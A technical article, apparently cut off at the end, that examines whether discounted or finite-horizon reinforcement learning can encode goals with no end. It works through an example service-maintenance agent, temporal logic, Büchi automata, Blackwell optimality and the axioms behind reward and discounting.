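# Can discounted, finite-horizon training encode goals that never end?

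## Rewards, episodes and goals without an end

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn it the most reward. The agent nearly always trains either in episodes, which end and then start afresh, or on an open-ended stream in which a reward counts for less the later it comes. Yet many of the goals people want agents to pursue have no end, such as keeping a service running, never losing a customer's data, or continuing to make backups. Whether such training can encode these goals is partly a mathematical question, with exact answers for idealised agents, and partly an empirical question about what trained systems do.

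### An agent that looks after a service

An agent in charge of an online shop might read the monitoring data once a minute and choose whether to wait, restart a server, install a patch or make a backup. Companies are already building agents of this kind. Google's *AI in SRE* (site reliability engineering, the job of keeping large online systems running) describes autonomous agents that mitigate faults and the strict guardrails on what they may execute.

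The standard model of such a situation is a Markov decision process, or MDP. It lists the states the shop can be in (say healthy, degraded and down), the actions, the starting state, and the probability of each next state given the current state and action. From "healthy", waiting might lead back to "healthy" with probability 0.999 and to "degraded" with probability 0.001. From "degraded", a restart might lead to "healthy" with probability 0.9 and to "down" with probability 0.1. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on the earlier history. Bista (2026) stresses in *Reinforcement Learning* that this is an assumption about how the modeller has described the state. If a server is slowly leaking memory and the state omits memory use, two shops that look equally healthy will behave differently an hour later.

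A policy is a rule that chooses the agent's action, possibly at random, based on the current state or the whole history so far. Together, a policy and an MDP produce a random infinite sequence of states. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) defines an objective as any function that assigns a number to each such sequence. The policy's value is the expected value of that number, which can be a sum of rewards or can indicate whether the sequence satisfies a logical condition.

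### Three ways to add up reward

Write $r_t$ for the reward at step $t$: for instance 1 for each minute the shop is up and 0 for each minute it is down. Three scores dominate the field, the total over $T$ steps, the discounted sum and the average reward:

$$V_T = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r_t\right], \qquad V_\gamma = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t\right], \qquad V_{\text{avg}} = \lim_{T\to\infty} \frac{V_T}{T}.$$

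The $T$-step total suits work with a known deadline, and its best policy usually changes as the deadline approaches. As Kaelbling, Littman and Moore explain in their survey *Reinforcement Learning* (1996), with $h$ steps left the agent takes the action that is best given $h$ steps, then the one that is best given $h-1$, and so on until the last step, where only the immediate reward counts. Suppose the shop agent's score stops at five in the afternoon, and a memory leak will bring the shop down overnight. The score gives the agent no reason to fix the leak. In a variant called receding-horizon control, the agent always acts as if $h$ steps remained. The deadline never gets closer, but the agent still ignores everything more than $h$ steps ahead.

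The discounted sum multiplies each reward by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is a number below 1. With a reward of 1 at every step, the sum is $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 100 when $\gamma = 0.99$. This figure, called the effective horizon, is also a rule of thumb for how many steps ahead the score reaches. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the first 100 steps carry about 63% of the total weight and the first 500 more than 99%. For an agent that acts once a minute, 100 steps is an hour and forty minutes, and a reward one day away has a weight of roughly one two-millionth. The discount factor is part of the objective, as the textbook *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) puts it, and is separate from the physical time between steps. An engineer who makes the shop agent act every second and leaves $\gamma$ at 0.99 therefore shortens its effective horizon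 to 100 seconds.

Discounting looks less arbitrary if it is read as a chance that the interaction ends. Dewanto and Gallagher (2021) recall in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* that if the interaction has a chance of $1-\gamma$ of ending at each step, whatever the agent does, the expected undiscounted total reward up to that random end equals the discounted sum. Some environments work like this, but a shop that its owners mean to keep open does not. A constant $\gamma$ also fits badly where the agent's actions change the chance of an ending, as they do for any agent that can crash the shop.

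Average reward depends only on long-run performance. A shop that is down for its whole first year and up ever after scores a perfect 1. Kaelbling and colleagues treat this insensitivity to early rewards as a defect and mention a refinement, bias optimality, which breaks ties between equal averages by the extra reward earned at the start. Another option is to add up all rewards forever without a discount, but Dewanto and Gallagher note that the sum may be infinite. A shop that is up 99% of the time and a shop that is up half the time would then both score infinity.

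The choice of score can change which action is best. Kaelbling and colleagues describe a small environment in which the agent chooses once, at the start, among three paths. Each path gives no reward for a few steps and then a constant reward forever: 2 per step after a delay of two steps, 10 after a delay of five, or 11 after a delay of six. In the shop, these could be a quick restart that helps a little, a patch that takes longer, and a rebuild that takes longest and works best.

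| Score | Restart (2 per step) | Patch (10 per step) | Rebuild (11 per step) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total over 5 steps | **6.0** | 0 | 0 |
| Discounted sum, γ = 0.9 | 16.2 | **59.0** | 58.5 |
| Average reward | 2 | 10 | **11** |

Under discounting the patch beats the rebuild by only about 1%, but that is enough to make it the best policy, and it is the wrong choice for anyone who means to run the shop for years. A longer horizon changes the $T$-step verdict too. With these rewards the patch wins for horizons from 6 to 15 steps, the two tie at 16, and the rebuild wins from 17 on. (The survey names the second action as best for a horizon of 1,000 steps. That looks like a slip, since the totals are 9,950 for the second action and 10,934 for the third.)

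### Long tasks and ongoing ones

In an episodic task, the interaction stops when the system reaches a terminal state, and a new episode begins from a fresh starting state. Episodes can vary in length. Murphy's overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of a conversation with a chatbot, whose length depends on the user and the replies. If the length is fixed and known in advance, the task is a finite-horizon problem. A continuing task has no natural end and no resets. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (Kazemi, Perez and colleagues, 2026) gives mazes and tic-tac-toe as examples of episodic tasks, and industrial process control as an example of a continuing task, in which the agent has to learn within a single lifetime.

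Authors disagree on how to score a continuing task. Murphy replaces the sum of rewards with the average. *A Survey of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) includes a discount factor in its definition of a continuing MDP. When a paper calls its setting "infinite-horizon", the score it uses still matters, because discounting makes the effective horizon finite.

A long task and an ongoing goal can look alike for months. Moving ten million customer records to a new database may take an agent a year, but the job ends with the last record, whereas keeping the shop online has no end point. Treating one kind of problem as the other can lead to badly wrong behaviour. *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning* (2026) compares a robot that must reach a goal once, at the lowest cost, with a robot that repeats the same task forever and is scored on its average cost per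 step. If the robot can circle in some region at almost no cost, the best policy for the average may be to stay there and never reach the goal. The two formulations agree only under certain conditions on the lengths and average costs of the loops available to the robot.

### Four goals in temporal logic

Some goals are easier to state as a condition on the whole history than as a reward for each step. Linear temporal logic (LTL), which computer scientists first used to specify how systems should behave, is a language for such conditions. It starts from labels that are true or false at each step, such as "up" or "backup", and adds four operators: X (at the next step), F (eventually), G (always) and U (one thing holds until another happens). Most of what follows uses only four short formulas.

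- F *goal*: at some step, the agent reaches the goal. The move to the new database gets finished, with no deadline.
- G *safe*: every step is safe. The shop never loses customer data.
- G F *visit*: from any moment on, another visit still lies ahead, which comes to the same as infinitely many visits. The agent never stops making backups.
- F G *stable*: from some moment on, the system is stable for good. The shop may have any finite number of outages first, and then no more.

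The order of G and F matters, because a shop that goes down for one minute every month satisfies G F *up* but violates F G *up*. Yang and colleagues show how familiar practice problems fit the scheme: balancing a pole on a cart is G *up*, getting a weak car up a hill is F *goal*, and swinging a pendulum upright and holding it there is F G *up*.

A history either satisfies an LTL formula or violates it. Since the environment is random, the value of a policy is the probability that the history satisfies the formula. Backups on days 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on fully satisfy G F *backup*, even though the share of days with a backup falls towards zero, as would the average of a reward that gives 1 per backup. Kazemi and colleagues give a similar example with two states, where one has the label that G F requires and the other gives all the reward. A policy that visits the first state ever more rarely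 fully satisfies the logical goal and still achieves the highest possible average reward. An owner who wants a backup every day has to specify that. The resulting goal is also endless, but it is of the G *safe* kind, which a single missed day violates.

Such goals may also require memory. Suppose the agent must send customers exactly one notice about a price change. The shop can be in the same state before and after the notice, but the right action differs. Yang and colleagues therefore allow policies that depend on the history, which are never needed to maximize a discounted sum of rewards on states.

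### How a finite automaton accepts an infinite sequence

Omega-regular goals are a somewhat larger class than LTL goals. For example, "a health check runs at every second step, and may or may not run at the steps in between" is omega-regular, but no LTL formula expresses it. The class is defined using Büchi automata. A Büchi automaton is a machine with finitely many states that reads the labels of one step at a time and moves along a matching transition. Some transitions are marked "accepting". The automaton accepts an infinite sequence if some way of reading the sequence takes accepting transitions infinitely often. A set of infinite sequences is omega-regular if some Büchi automaton accepts exactly the sequences in it. Acceptance depends on the whole infinite run, so the automaton never outputs a verdict.

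The automaton for G F *backup* needs only one state, which has an accepting transition back to itself for steps with a backup and a non-accepting one for steps without. The automaton for G *safe* repeats an accepting transition as long as every step is safe. The first unsafe step moves it permanently to a state with no accepting transitions. The automaton for F *goal* repeats a non-accepting transition until the goal appears, then moves to a state where every transition is accepting.

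In its first state, the automaton for F G *stable* may either stay or jump to a second state, where only stable steps have a transition and all of those are accepting. The sequence passes if at least one choice of when to jump works, which requires a jump after the last disturbance. Such a choice can be difficult for an agent, because the right moment may depend on future events. Kazemi and colleagues use automata that are "good for MDPs", whose choices an agent can make as it goes along without lowering its best chance of success. Every omega-regular goal has such an automaton.

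### What a finite record can settle

Now suppose the owner of the shop reads the agent's log after a month, or after a century. What can any finite log prove?

| Goal | Can a finite log prove success? | Can a finite log prove failure? |
|---|---|---|
| Something decided within H steps | Yes | Yes |
| F *goal* | Yes, once the goal appears | No |
| G *safe* | No | Yes, at the first unsafe step |
| G F *visit* | No | No |
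| F G *stable* | No | No |

The last two rows hold because any finite log can be continued in a way that satisfies the formula or in a way that violates it. If a backup happens every day forever after the log ends, the full history satisfies G F *backup*, but if no backup ever happens again, the full history violates it. The log therefore doesn't determine whether the formula holds. The same argument applies to F G *stable*, with endless calm in one continuation and endless outages in the other.

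The first row is included for contrast. Yang and colleagues call a formula finitary if there is some number of steps $H$ such that any two infinite sequences with the same first $H$ steps either both satisfy the formula or both violate it. "The shop is up now and at the next step" is finitary with $H = 2$. "The agent finishes the move within 500,000 steps", about a year at one step a minute, is also finitary. $H$ can be any finite size, so the definition makes precise the distinction between a long task and an ongoing goal. F *goal* is not finitary, even though it sounds like a task that finishes. Success ends it, but without a deadline, no finite number of steps can establish that the agent has failed.

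The discussion so far covers only what we can infer from a log by logic alone. Knowing the environment lets us infer more. If the agent has destroyed the only copy of the customer records, anyone who understands the shop knows that the move to the new database will never be complete, although the formula F *goal* is still formally open. A learning agent starts without that knowledge and has to get it from finite experience.

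### Four meanings of "encode"

Whether bounded training can encode an unbounded goal is several questions, and a yes to one does not imply a yes to the others. Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021) distinguish three of these questions in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, which studies how to turn logical goals into rewards.

A person who writes rewards for a goal wants every policy that is optimal for the rewards to be optimal for the goal too. That person usually does not know the transition probabilities, so the method for turning the goal into rewards has to work whatever those probabilities are. Such a method is an optimality-preserving translation.

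A policy that is nearly best for the rewards can be as bad as possible for the goal. In practice, this may matter more than whether the best policy for the rewards is also best for the goal, because learning algorithms rarely find the exact optimum. Suppose the shop agent earns 1 for each step until the first loss of customer data and nothing after it, with $\gamma = 0.99$. A policy that never risks the data scores 100 and satisfies "never lose data" with probability 1, so it is best for both the rewards and the goal. A policy with a one-in-a-million risk of loss at every step scores 99.99, a difference too small to detect in most training runs. Yet it satisfies the goal with probability 0, because a constant risk repeated forever is certain to lead to a loss eventually.

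Finite data may not be enough for the agent to find a good policy, since a fault that strikes once in ten years may be missing from the training data. Alur and colleagues distinguish two standards for learning algorithms. The weaker standard is convergence to the best policy in the limit, which doesn't establish when to stop. The stronger standard, a PAC guarantee, requires a bound, known in advance, on the experience the algorithm needs before it is probably close to the best.

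Does the trained agent keep pursuing the goal after the training horizon? Theorems about optimal policies do not answer this question, because it concerns the particular system that training produces, while the other three concern ideal policies and the algorithms that search for them. An agent trained in eight-hour episodes and then run for a year will encounter disks that fill up over weeks and security certificates that expire after months, and perhaps neither occurred in any episode. Two policies that act alike in every episode earn the same reward, however differently they would act in the third month, so the training reward cannot help to choose between them.

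## How the discount factor changes which policy is best

The discount factor alone can lead an agent to choose a policy that its owner would reject, even if the agent knows its environment perfectly and can compute any optimum.

### Patch or repair

Suppose a fault slows the shop down. At each step the agent can patch the fault, which earns 1 for that step and leaves the fault in place, or start a proper repair. The repair earns 0 for $D$ steps and then 2 per step forever. Nothing here is random. Always patching and repairing at once have the discounted sums

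$$V_{\text{patch}} = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}, \qquad V_{\text{repair}} = \frac{2\gamma^{D}}{1-\gamma}.$$

The denominators are equal, so repairing is better exactly when $\gamma^D > 1/2$. For a repair that takes 20 steps, $\gamma$ must exceed about 0.966. At $\gamma = 0.95$, patching is worth 20 and repairing 14.3, so the best policy leaves the fault in place forever. At $\gamma = 0.99$, patching is worth 100 and repairing 163.6. If the repair takes 1,000 steps, the threshold rises to about 0.9993, and at $\gamma = 0.99$ repairing is worth less than 0.01, while patching is still worth 100.

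At the break-even point, the effective horizon, $1/(1-\gamma)$, is about 29 steps for the 20-step repair and about 1,443 for the 1,000-step one, or roughly 1.44 times the delay in both cases. This is because a reward loses half its weight about every $0.69/(1-\gamma)$ steps, and a repair that doubles the income breaks even when its delay equals this half-life. A large enough reward can outweigh any delay, even one longer than the effective horizon, but the reward required grows exponentially with the delay. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a delay of 100 steps is worth accepting if the later income is at least 2.7 times as large, whereas a delay of 1,000 steps requires an income more than 23,000 times as large.

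Small changes in $\gamma$ have large effects when $\gamma$ is close to 1. Pitis (2019) notes in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* that going from 0.990 to 0.991 raises the value of a constant income by more than 10%. The threshold also depends on the length of a step. If the agent acts every second, the 20-minute repair takes 1,200 steps, and the threshold rises from 0.966 to 0.9994.

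Any fixed $\gamma$ gives the wrong answer if the repair is long enough. A discount factor of 0.9999, for example, gives the right answer for repairs of up to 6,931 steps, nearly five days at one step a minute, but the wrong one for a repair of 7,000 steps. A designer can avoid this by choosing $\gamma$ after seeing the environment, but not if $\gamma$ must be fixed in advance for environments with no limit on the delay.

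### Why the ranking settles as γ approaches 1

*Discrete Dynamic Programming* (Blackwell, 1962) studied the undiscounted problem as the limit of discounted ones. It showed that any given MDP with finitely many states and actions has at least one policy that is best for every discount factor sufficiently close to 1. Such a policy is called Blackwell-optimal.

*Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (Grand-Clément and Petrik, 2023) outlines the proof. For a discounted sum, it is enough to consider policies that always take the same action in a given state. Under such a policy, the value of a state is the reward there plus $\gamma$ times the expected value of the next state. Together, these equations form the linear system $v = r + \gamma P v$, where $P$ holds the transition probabilities under the policy. By Cramer's rule, each state's value is one polynomial in $\gamma$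 divided by another.

The difference between two policies' values is then also a ratio of polynomials. A polynomial that is not zero everywhere has finitely many roots, so either the two policies tie at every $\gamma$ or their ranking flips at finitely many crossing points. With finitely many policies and states, the whole environment also has finitely many crossing points. Between the largest of these and 1, no ranking changes, so a policy that is best at one such $\gamma$ is best at all of them. In patch or repair, the difference is $(2\gamma^D - 1)/(1-\gamma)$, and the only crossing point is $2^{-1/D}$.

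The word "finite" is essential. Suppose the agent could choose among infinitely many repairs, where the $n$-th takes $n$ steps and then gives a reward of $2 - 1/n$ on every later step. The 7-step repair is best at $\gamma = 0.99$, and the 71-step repair is best at $\gamma = 0.9999$. The best repair keeps getting longer as $\gamma$ approaches 1, so no Blackwell-optimal policy exists. There is also no highest average reward, because the averages approach 2 but never reach it.

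### The Blackwell discount factor

Blackwell's theorem guarantees that a Blackwell-optimal policy exists, but computing one with ordinary discounted methods requires a specific discount factor. Grand-Clément and Petrik show that the threshold above which a Blackwell-optimal policy remains best can be too low for this purpose, because a policy that is not Blackwell-optimal may tie with it at a higher discount factor.

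In their example, an agent chooses once among three actions. The first earns 1 immediately. The second earns 6 after one step and loses 8 after two, so it is worth $6\gamma - 8\gamma^2$. The third earns 8/3 after one step and loses 16/9 after two. The second action is best between $\gamma = 1/4$ and $\gamma = 1/2$, and from 1/2 upwards the first is among the best. But at $\gamma = 3/4$ the third is also worth 1, so an algorithm that solves the problem there may return the third action, which is not best at any higher value.

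Grand-Clément and Petrik therefore define the Blackwell discount factor, $\gamma_{\text{bw}}$, as the lowest threshold above which the discounted-optimal policies are exactly the Blackwell-optimal ones. In the example it is 3/4. It exists in every finite MDP because the largest crossing point from the proof above bounds it from above.

An engineer can't safely find the threshold by raising $\gamma$ until the best policy stops changing. Given any even number of points anywhere between 0 and 1, Grand-Clément and Petrik construct an environment with two policies whose ranking flips at each point. In one example, the ranking flips at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. An engineer who gets the same policy at 0.9 and 0.99 may still find that the best policy changes at 0.9999.

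One discount factor can work for every environment in a finite, known set. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies this fact to models trained on reasoning problems. Each problem is a finite-horizon MDP with its own threshold below 1, and any $\gamma$ above the largest threshold works for the whole set. A problem outside the set may have a higher threshold, so the argument does not cover it. For repairs of every possible length, the thresholds get arbitrarily close to 1.

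### How close to 1 is close enough?

Grand-Clément and Petrik bound the Blackwell discount factor without first solving the environment, by working out how close to 1 a crossing point can be. They set the difference between two policies' values to zero and clear the denominators, which gives a polynomial equation in $\gamma$. With $n$ states, the polynomial has degree $2n-1$, and 1 is always a root, even though the discounted values are undefined there. If all rewards and probabilities are fractions with a common denominator, multiplying through gives integer coefficients of limited size. A 1979 theorem by Rump guarantees a minimum distance between any two different roots of such a polynomial. The crossing point and 1 are both roots, so they must be at least that far apart.

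The calculation uses the number of states, the common denominator and a limit on the size of the rewards, with no assumption about how the states connect. It works only with fractions, because otherwise two policies could be arbitrarily close to a tie. If a 20-step repair raised the income from 1 to only 1.001, the threshold would be 0.99995, and a smaller improvement would push it closer to 1 without adding any states.

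The first bound was astronomically cautious. Take a shop with three states, probabilities in thousandths, and a reward of 1 when it is up and 0 otherwise. The 2023 formula gives an effective horizon of more than $10^{121}$ steps. Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues (2026), in *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality*, improve on it by comparing only policies that differ in a single state. For whole-number rewards of size at most $W$ and a common denominator $M$ for the probabilities, they prove

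$$\frac{\gamma_{\text{bw}}}{1-\gamma_{\text{bw}}} \;\le\; 4\,W M^{\,n-1}\binom{n+1}{\lfloor (n+1)/2\rfloor}.$$

For the same shop this comes to 24 million steps, or about 46 years at one step a minute. This is a worst-case figure, so it can still be far too high for a given environment. For example, the 20-step repair can be modeled with 21 states. The formula then gives an effective horizon of about 5.6 million steps, although 30 steps are enough.

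Some environments do need such extreme values. Allamigeon and colleagues describe one in which the agent can rest for zero reward or attempt a climb. With ten states, each attempt gives a reward of −1 and requires nine successes in a row, each with probability 1/10. Any failure sends the agent back to the start. At the top, it receives a reward of 1 per step forever. An agent that keeps trying is certain to reach the top eventually, so trying is Blackwell-optimal, but it beats resting only if the effective horizon reaches about a billion steps. Each additional state multiplies that horizon by ten. In their family of examples, the dependence on $M$ matches the upper bound exactly, so no proof can remove the factor $M^{n-1}$ from the bound.

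The requirement is easier to meet in weakly communicating environments, where the agent can get from any state to any other, apart from states that it leaves for good under every policy. *Thresholds for sensitive optimality and Blackwell optimality in stochastic games* (Gaubert, Grand-Clément and Katz, 2025) cites an earlier result that $\gamma \ge 1 - \varepsilon/H$ suffices in these environments, where $H$ is the diameter, a measure of how long such journeys take, and $\varepsilon$ is the acceptable error. Patch or repair is not weakly communicating, because a repaired shop never breaks again.

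A planner who has the full model can still use an extreme $\gamma$. Grand-Clément and Petrik note that interior-point methods, a family of algorithms for linear programs, still find the optimum in polynomial time. Learning from samples is harder. Allamigeon and colleagues mention model-free methods whose complexity grows with the cube of the effective horizon, and the cube of 24 million is above $10^{22}$. High discount factors also make learning less stable. Another difficulty is the need for the probabilities to have a common denominator. Allamigeon and colleagues observe that one arises naturally when someone estimates probabilities as frequencies in a dataset, but the bound then applies to the estimated shop. The real shop may have slightly different probabilities and a higher threshold, and identifying its Blackwell-optimal policy from data is a separate problem.

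### What average reward leaves out

Scoring the agent on its average reward avoids the problem caused by discounting. In patch or repair, the average is 2 for repairing and 1 for patching, whatever the delay. But an agent that patches for a million steps before starting the repair also averages exactly 2, so this score gives it no reason to start sooner.

| Policy (20-step repair) | γ = 0.95 | γ = 0.99 | Average reward | Blackwell-optimal? |
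|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch forever | **20.0** | 100.0 | 1 | No |
| Repair at once | 14.3 | **163.6** | **2** | Yes |
| Patch for a million steps, then repair | **20.0** | 100.0 | **2** | No |

(In the column for γ = 0.95, patching forever is ahead of the delayed repair by an amount far too small to show.)

The late repair loses the owner a million units of reward, one for each step of delay. The effect of that loss on the average reward per step shrinks to zero as the history grows. The same is true for a policy without memory that starts the repair with a probability of one in a million at each step. Waiting one more step never lowers the long-run average, but an agent that keeps waiting forever gets half of what it could have had.

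Blackwell optimality does distinguish between the two repairs. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the value of repairing at once approaches $2/(1-\gamma) - 40$, and that of the late repair approaches $2/(1-\gamma) - 1{,}000{,}040$. The first term contains the average reward, which is the same for both. The second term, the bias, includes the reward lost to the delay. Bias optimality compares policies by average first, then by bias. The expansion has further terms in rising powers of $1-\gamma$, which Allamigeon and colleagues treat as a sequence of increasingly strict criteria, starting with the average and then the bias. A policy that is best by every criterion is Blackwell-optimal. With $n$ states, checking the terms up to the power $n-2$ is always enough.

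Optimality criteria stricter than average reward and bias matter when two policies differ only in the timing of their rewards. A single payment of 10 has an average of zero and the same bias whether it arrives today or tomorrow. Blackwell optimality favours the payment today, because 10 exceeds $10\gamma$ for every $\gamma$ below 1.

Blackwell optimality isn't the right goal for every owner, because under it any lasting improvement justifies any finite delay. A repair that closed the shop for ten million minutes, about 19 years, would be Blackwell-optimal if it doubled the income afterwards, but an owner who expects to retire in ten years would be right to refuse it. Whether a designer should discount at all, and at what rate, depends on what the designer wants.

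### Must a designer discount at a constant rate?

The classic argument for a constant $\gamma$ is that it keeps plans stable. With other discount functions, an agent can plan to start a repair next week and, when next week comes, prefer to put it off again. Strotz showed in 1955 that if a reward's weight depends only on how far ahead it lies, geometric discounting, $\gamma^t$, is the only kind under which plans never change in this way. Lattimore and Hutter (2011) restate this result in *Time Consistent Discounting* and extend the analysis to discount functions that also depend on the agent's age, where other functions can keep plans stable too.

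One of these is power discounting, which gives the reward at age $t$ the weight $t^{-\beta}$ for some $\beta$ above 1. *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation* (2017) recommends it because it is time-consistent and its effective horizon grows with age. In patch or repair with $\beta = 2$, the best policy is to patch for 48 steps before starting the 20-step repair, and for 2,414 steps before starting the 1,000-step repair. The agent eventually starts a repair of any length, which no constant $\gamma$ can achieve. But it delays even short repairs by about 2.4 times their length, and resetting its age $t$ would make it short-sighted again.

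Pitis asks what rational preferences require and starts from seven axioms. They apply to preferences over prospects, where a prospect is a starting state together with a policy to follow from there. The first four are the usual axioms of expected utility theory: asymmetry, negative transitivity, independence and continuity. Together they yield a numerical utility for each prospect. The other three concern time:

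- Irrelevance of unrealizable actions: two policies that produce the same behaviour from a given state are equally good there.
- Dynamic consistency: the agent ranks its future plans in the same way just before and just after it takes an action.
- Horizon continuity: if the agent follows a policy for $n$ steps and then switches to another, the utility approaches that of never switching as $n$ grows.

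Dynamic consistency does most of the work. Before and after the action, the agent has two utility functions that rank the same plans in the same way, including random mixtures of plans. Expected utility theory allows such functions to differ only by a constant and a positive factor. Hence

$$U(s, a, \Pi) = R(s,a) + \Gamma(s,a)\,\mathbb{E}\left[U(s', \Pi)\right],$$

where the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, lands in $s'$ and follows policy $\Pi$ from then on. $R$ has the role of a reward and $\Gamma$ that of a discount factor. But nothing in the axioms makes $\Gamma$ the same for every state and action, or even keeps it below 1 everywhere, as long as the future is discounted in the long run. An MDP with a constant $\gamma$ satisfies all seven axioms without following from them.

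Pitis gives an example of preferences that seem sensible but that no constant $\gamma$ can reproduce. An agent walks along a cliff forever on one of three paths, and it can jump down a level but never climb back. Staying on the high path has utility 50, staying on the middle path 0 and staying on the low path 100. Pitis also assigns utilities to mixed plans, such as staying up for a while and then descending. In an MDP with constant $\gamma$, the utilities of the plans that end on the low path determine the reward for one step on each higher path, and repeating that reward forever determines the value of staying there. At $\gamma = 0.9$, this gives −30 for staying on the high path and −20 for staying on the middle one, instead of 50 and 0. The MDP therefore ranks these two paths in the wrong order, and it does so at every $\gamma$ below 1.

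A designer can keep $\gamma$ constant by choosing rewards to fit it. Pitis proves that for any $\gamma$, exactly one reward function gives an MDP in which the optimal policy and its values match the true utilities. That function is $R(s,a) = U^*(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[U^*(s')]$, where $U^*$ is the utility of acting optimally. With these rewards, an agent with $\gamma = 0.95$ would carry out the 20-step repair. However, the designer must already know the transition probabilities and the utility of the best policy, so the translation from utilities to rewards depends on those probabilities. It also doesn't guarantee that suboptimal policies are ranked correctly, and Pitis warns that an agent may never find the optimal one.

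*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) examines Richard Sutton's claim that all goals and purposes can be thought of as maximizing the expected sum of a reward. It starts from preferences over finite histories instead of prospects. The axioms of expected utility alone allow a reward for each step, equal to the increase in utility that the step brings, but this reward may depend on the entire history. To make the reward depend only on the latest observation and action, the paper adds an axiom called temporal γ-indifference. Under this axiom, putting the same step $t$ in front of any two futures shrinks the strength of the preference between them by a factor $\gamma(t)$, which may depend on the step but not on the futures.

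Their theorem, which they also formalised in the proof language Lean, is that preferences satisfy these five axioms exactly when they follow from a utility with $u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$, where $t \cdot h$ is the history $h$ with step $t$ in front. Here $\gamma(t)$ can be any number from 0 to 1, including 1. If it is always 1, the designer does not mind which of two futures is delayed by a step. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, similarly found that preferences that don't depend on the past generally need a multiplier alongside the reward, and that a plain sum suffices only under a further axiom, additivity. A variable factor also suits agents that can crash the shop, since a risky action can have a lower $\gamma(t)$ than a safe one.

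These results depend on the axioms, which some ordinary goals violate. Suppose the owner wants the highest uptime that keeps expected repair costs under a cap. Bowling and colleagues show that goals of this form can violate independence and continuity. A plan that exceeds the cap ranks below any plan within it, but a coin flip between the expensive plan and a very cheap one may have an expected cost under the cap, and the ranking can then reverse. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also objects to completeness, because it excludes goals involving values that a designer cannot compare, and notes that independence rules out risk aversion.

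Pitis's horizon continuity is the decisive axiom for goals that never end. Average reward violates it, because patching for $n$ steps and then repairing has an average of 2 for every $n$, while patching forever has an average of 1. "Never lose customer data" also violates it, because a policy that protects the data for $n$ steps and then deletes them has utility 0 however large $n$ is, while protecting the data forever has utility 1. Pitis's framework therefore excludes the preferences of someone who holds such a goal literally, and letting $\Gamma$ vary does not change that.

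Bowling and colleagues instead prefer one policy to another if, from some step $N$ onwards, its history so far is always at least as good. With $\gamma(t) = 1$, this means comparing running totals. The policy with the higher average eventually stays ahead, and if the averages are equal, the one with the higher bias does. Repairing at once therefore beats the late repair, by a million at every sufficiently late step. The rule can leave two policies unranked, as when one repeatedly earns 1, 0, 0, 1 and the other 0, 1, 1, 0, because each keeps overtaking the other. The rule also compares policies only by their finite histories. For "never stop making backups", which no finite log can confirm or refute, the designer would first have to find preferences over finite logs that lead to the same choice of policy.

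## Discounting when policies are approximate

If the discount factor γ is too low in a known environment with finitely many states, raising it past the Blackwell discount factor solves the problem. But an agent in a large environment cannot store a separate choice for every state, so it uses a neural network, which can represent only some policies, and trains it on limited data. Under these conditions, learning with a high γ is hard, and a lower one sometimes produces a better policy.

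### Is there a best policy to find?

Naik, Shariff and colleagues (2019), in *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem*, argue that discounting does not fit continuing tasks at all once function approximation comes in. Function approximation means replacing a table, with an entry for every state, by a formula with fewer adjustable numbers, such as a neural network. Their argument runs as follows:

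1. In a continuing task, the usual definition calls a policy optimal if its discounted value is at least as high as that of every other policy, from every state.
2. This definition does not rank every pair of policies. If one policy is better from some states and worse from others, neither is above the other.
3. That does no harm if the agent can represent every policy, because one policy is then best from all states at once, as Bellman and Dreyfus proved in 1959.
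4. A network usually cannot represent that policy, and among the policies it can represent, there is usually none that is best from every state.

So "the best policy the network can represent" has no meaning until someone supplies a single number by which to rank policies.

Suppose the shop alternates between a busy minute and a quiet one, and the network's inputs do not distinguish the two, so the policy must act the same way in both. Serving customers earns 1 in a busy minute and nothing in a quiet one. Maintenance earns 1.05 in a quiet minute and nothing in a busy one. At γ = 0.9 the values are:

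| Policy | From a busy minute | From a quiet minute | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always serve | 5.26 | 4.74 | 0.500 |
| Always maintain | 4.97 | 5.53 | 0.525 |
| Serve when busy, maintain when quiet (the network cannot represent this) | 10.24 | 10.26 | 1.025 |

Always serving is better when starting in a busy minute, but always maintaining is better when starting in a quiet one. Choosing at random doesn't help, because maintaining more often raises the value of starting in a quiet minute and lowers the value of starting in a busy one.

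The discounted sum from a fixed starting state is a single number, and it does rank these policies: if the shop opens in a busy minute, always serving ranks first. Naik and colleagues consider this objective and reject it because it gives too much weight to the start of a task that never ends, and the agent may never see its starting state again. They also consider weighting the states in some other fixed way, but the designer would then have to choose the weights and tell the agent about them. A discounted objective therefore exists as soon as the designer fixes a starting state, so the title of their paper is stronger than the argument. The dispute is over whether that objective is sensible for a continuing task. In the example it isn't, because the way the shop runs for years would depend on whether its first minute happened to be busy.

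Naik and colleagues recommend average reward, under which always maintaining ranks first. They add that scoring each policy with a single number guarantees a best representable policy, but this can fail when there are infinitely many policies. Their averages may approach a limit that none of them reaches, as with the endless list of ever longer repairs. The definition of average reward that Naik and colleagues use also requires that a policy's average not depend on where it starts, which isn't true if the shop may or may not have lost its data for good.

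### The average-reward identity

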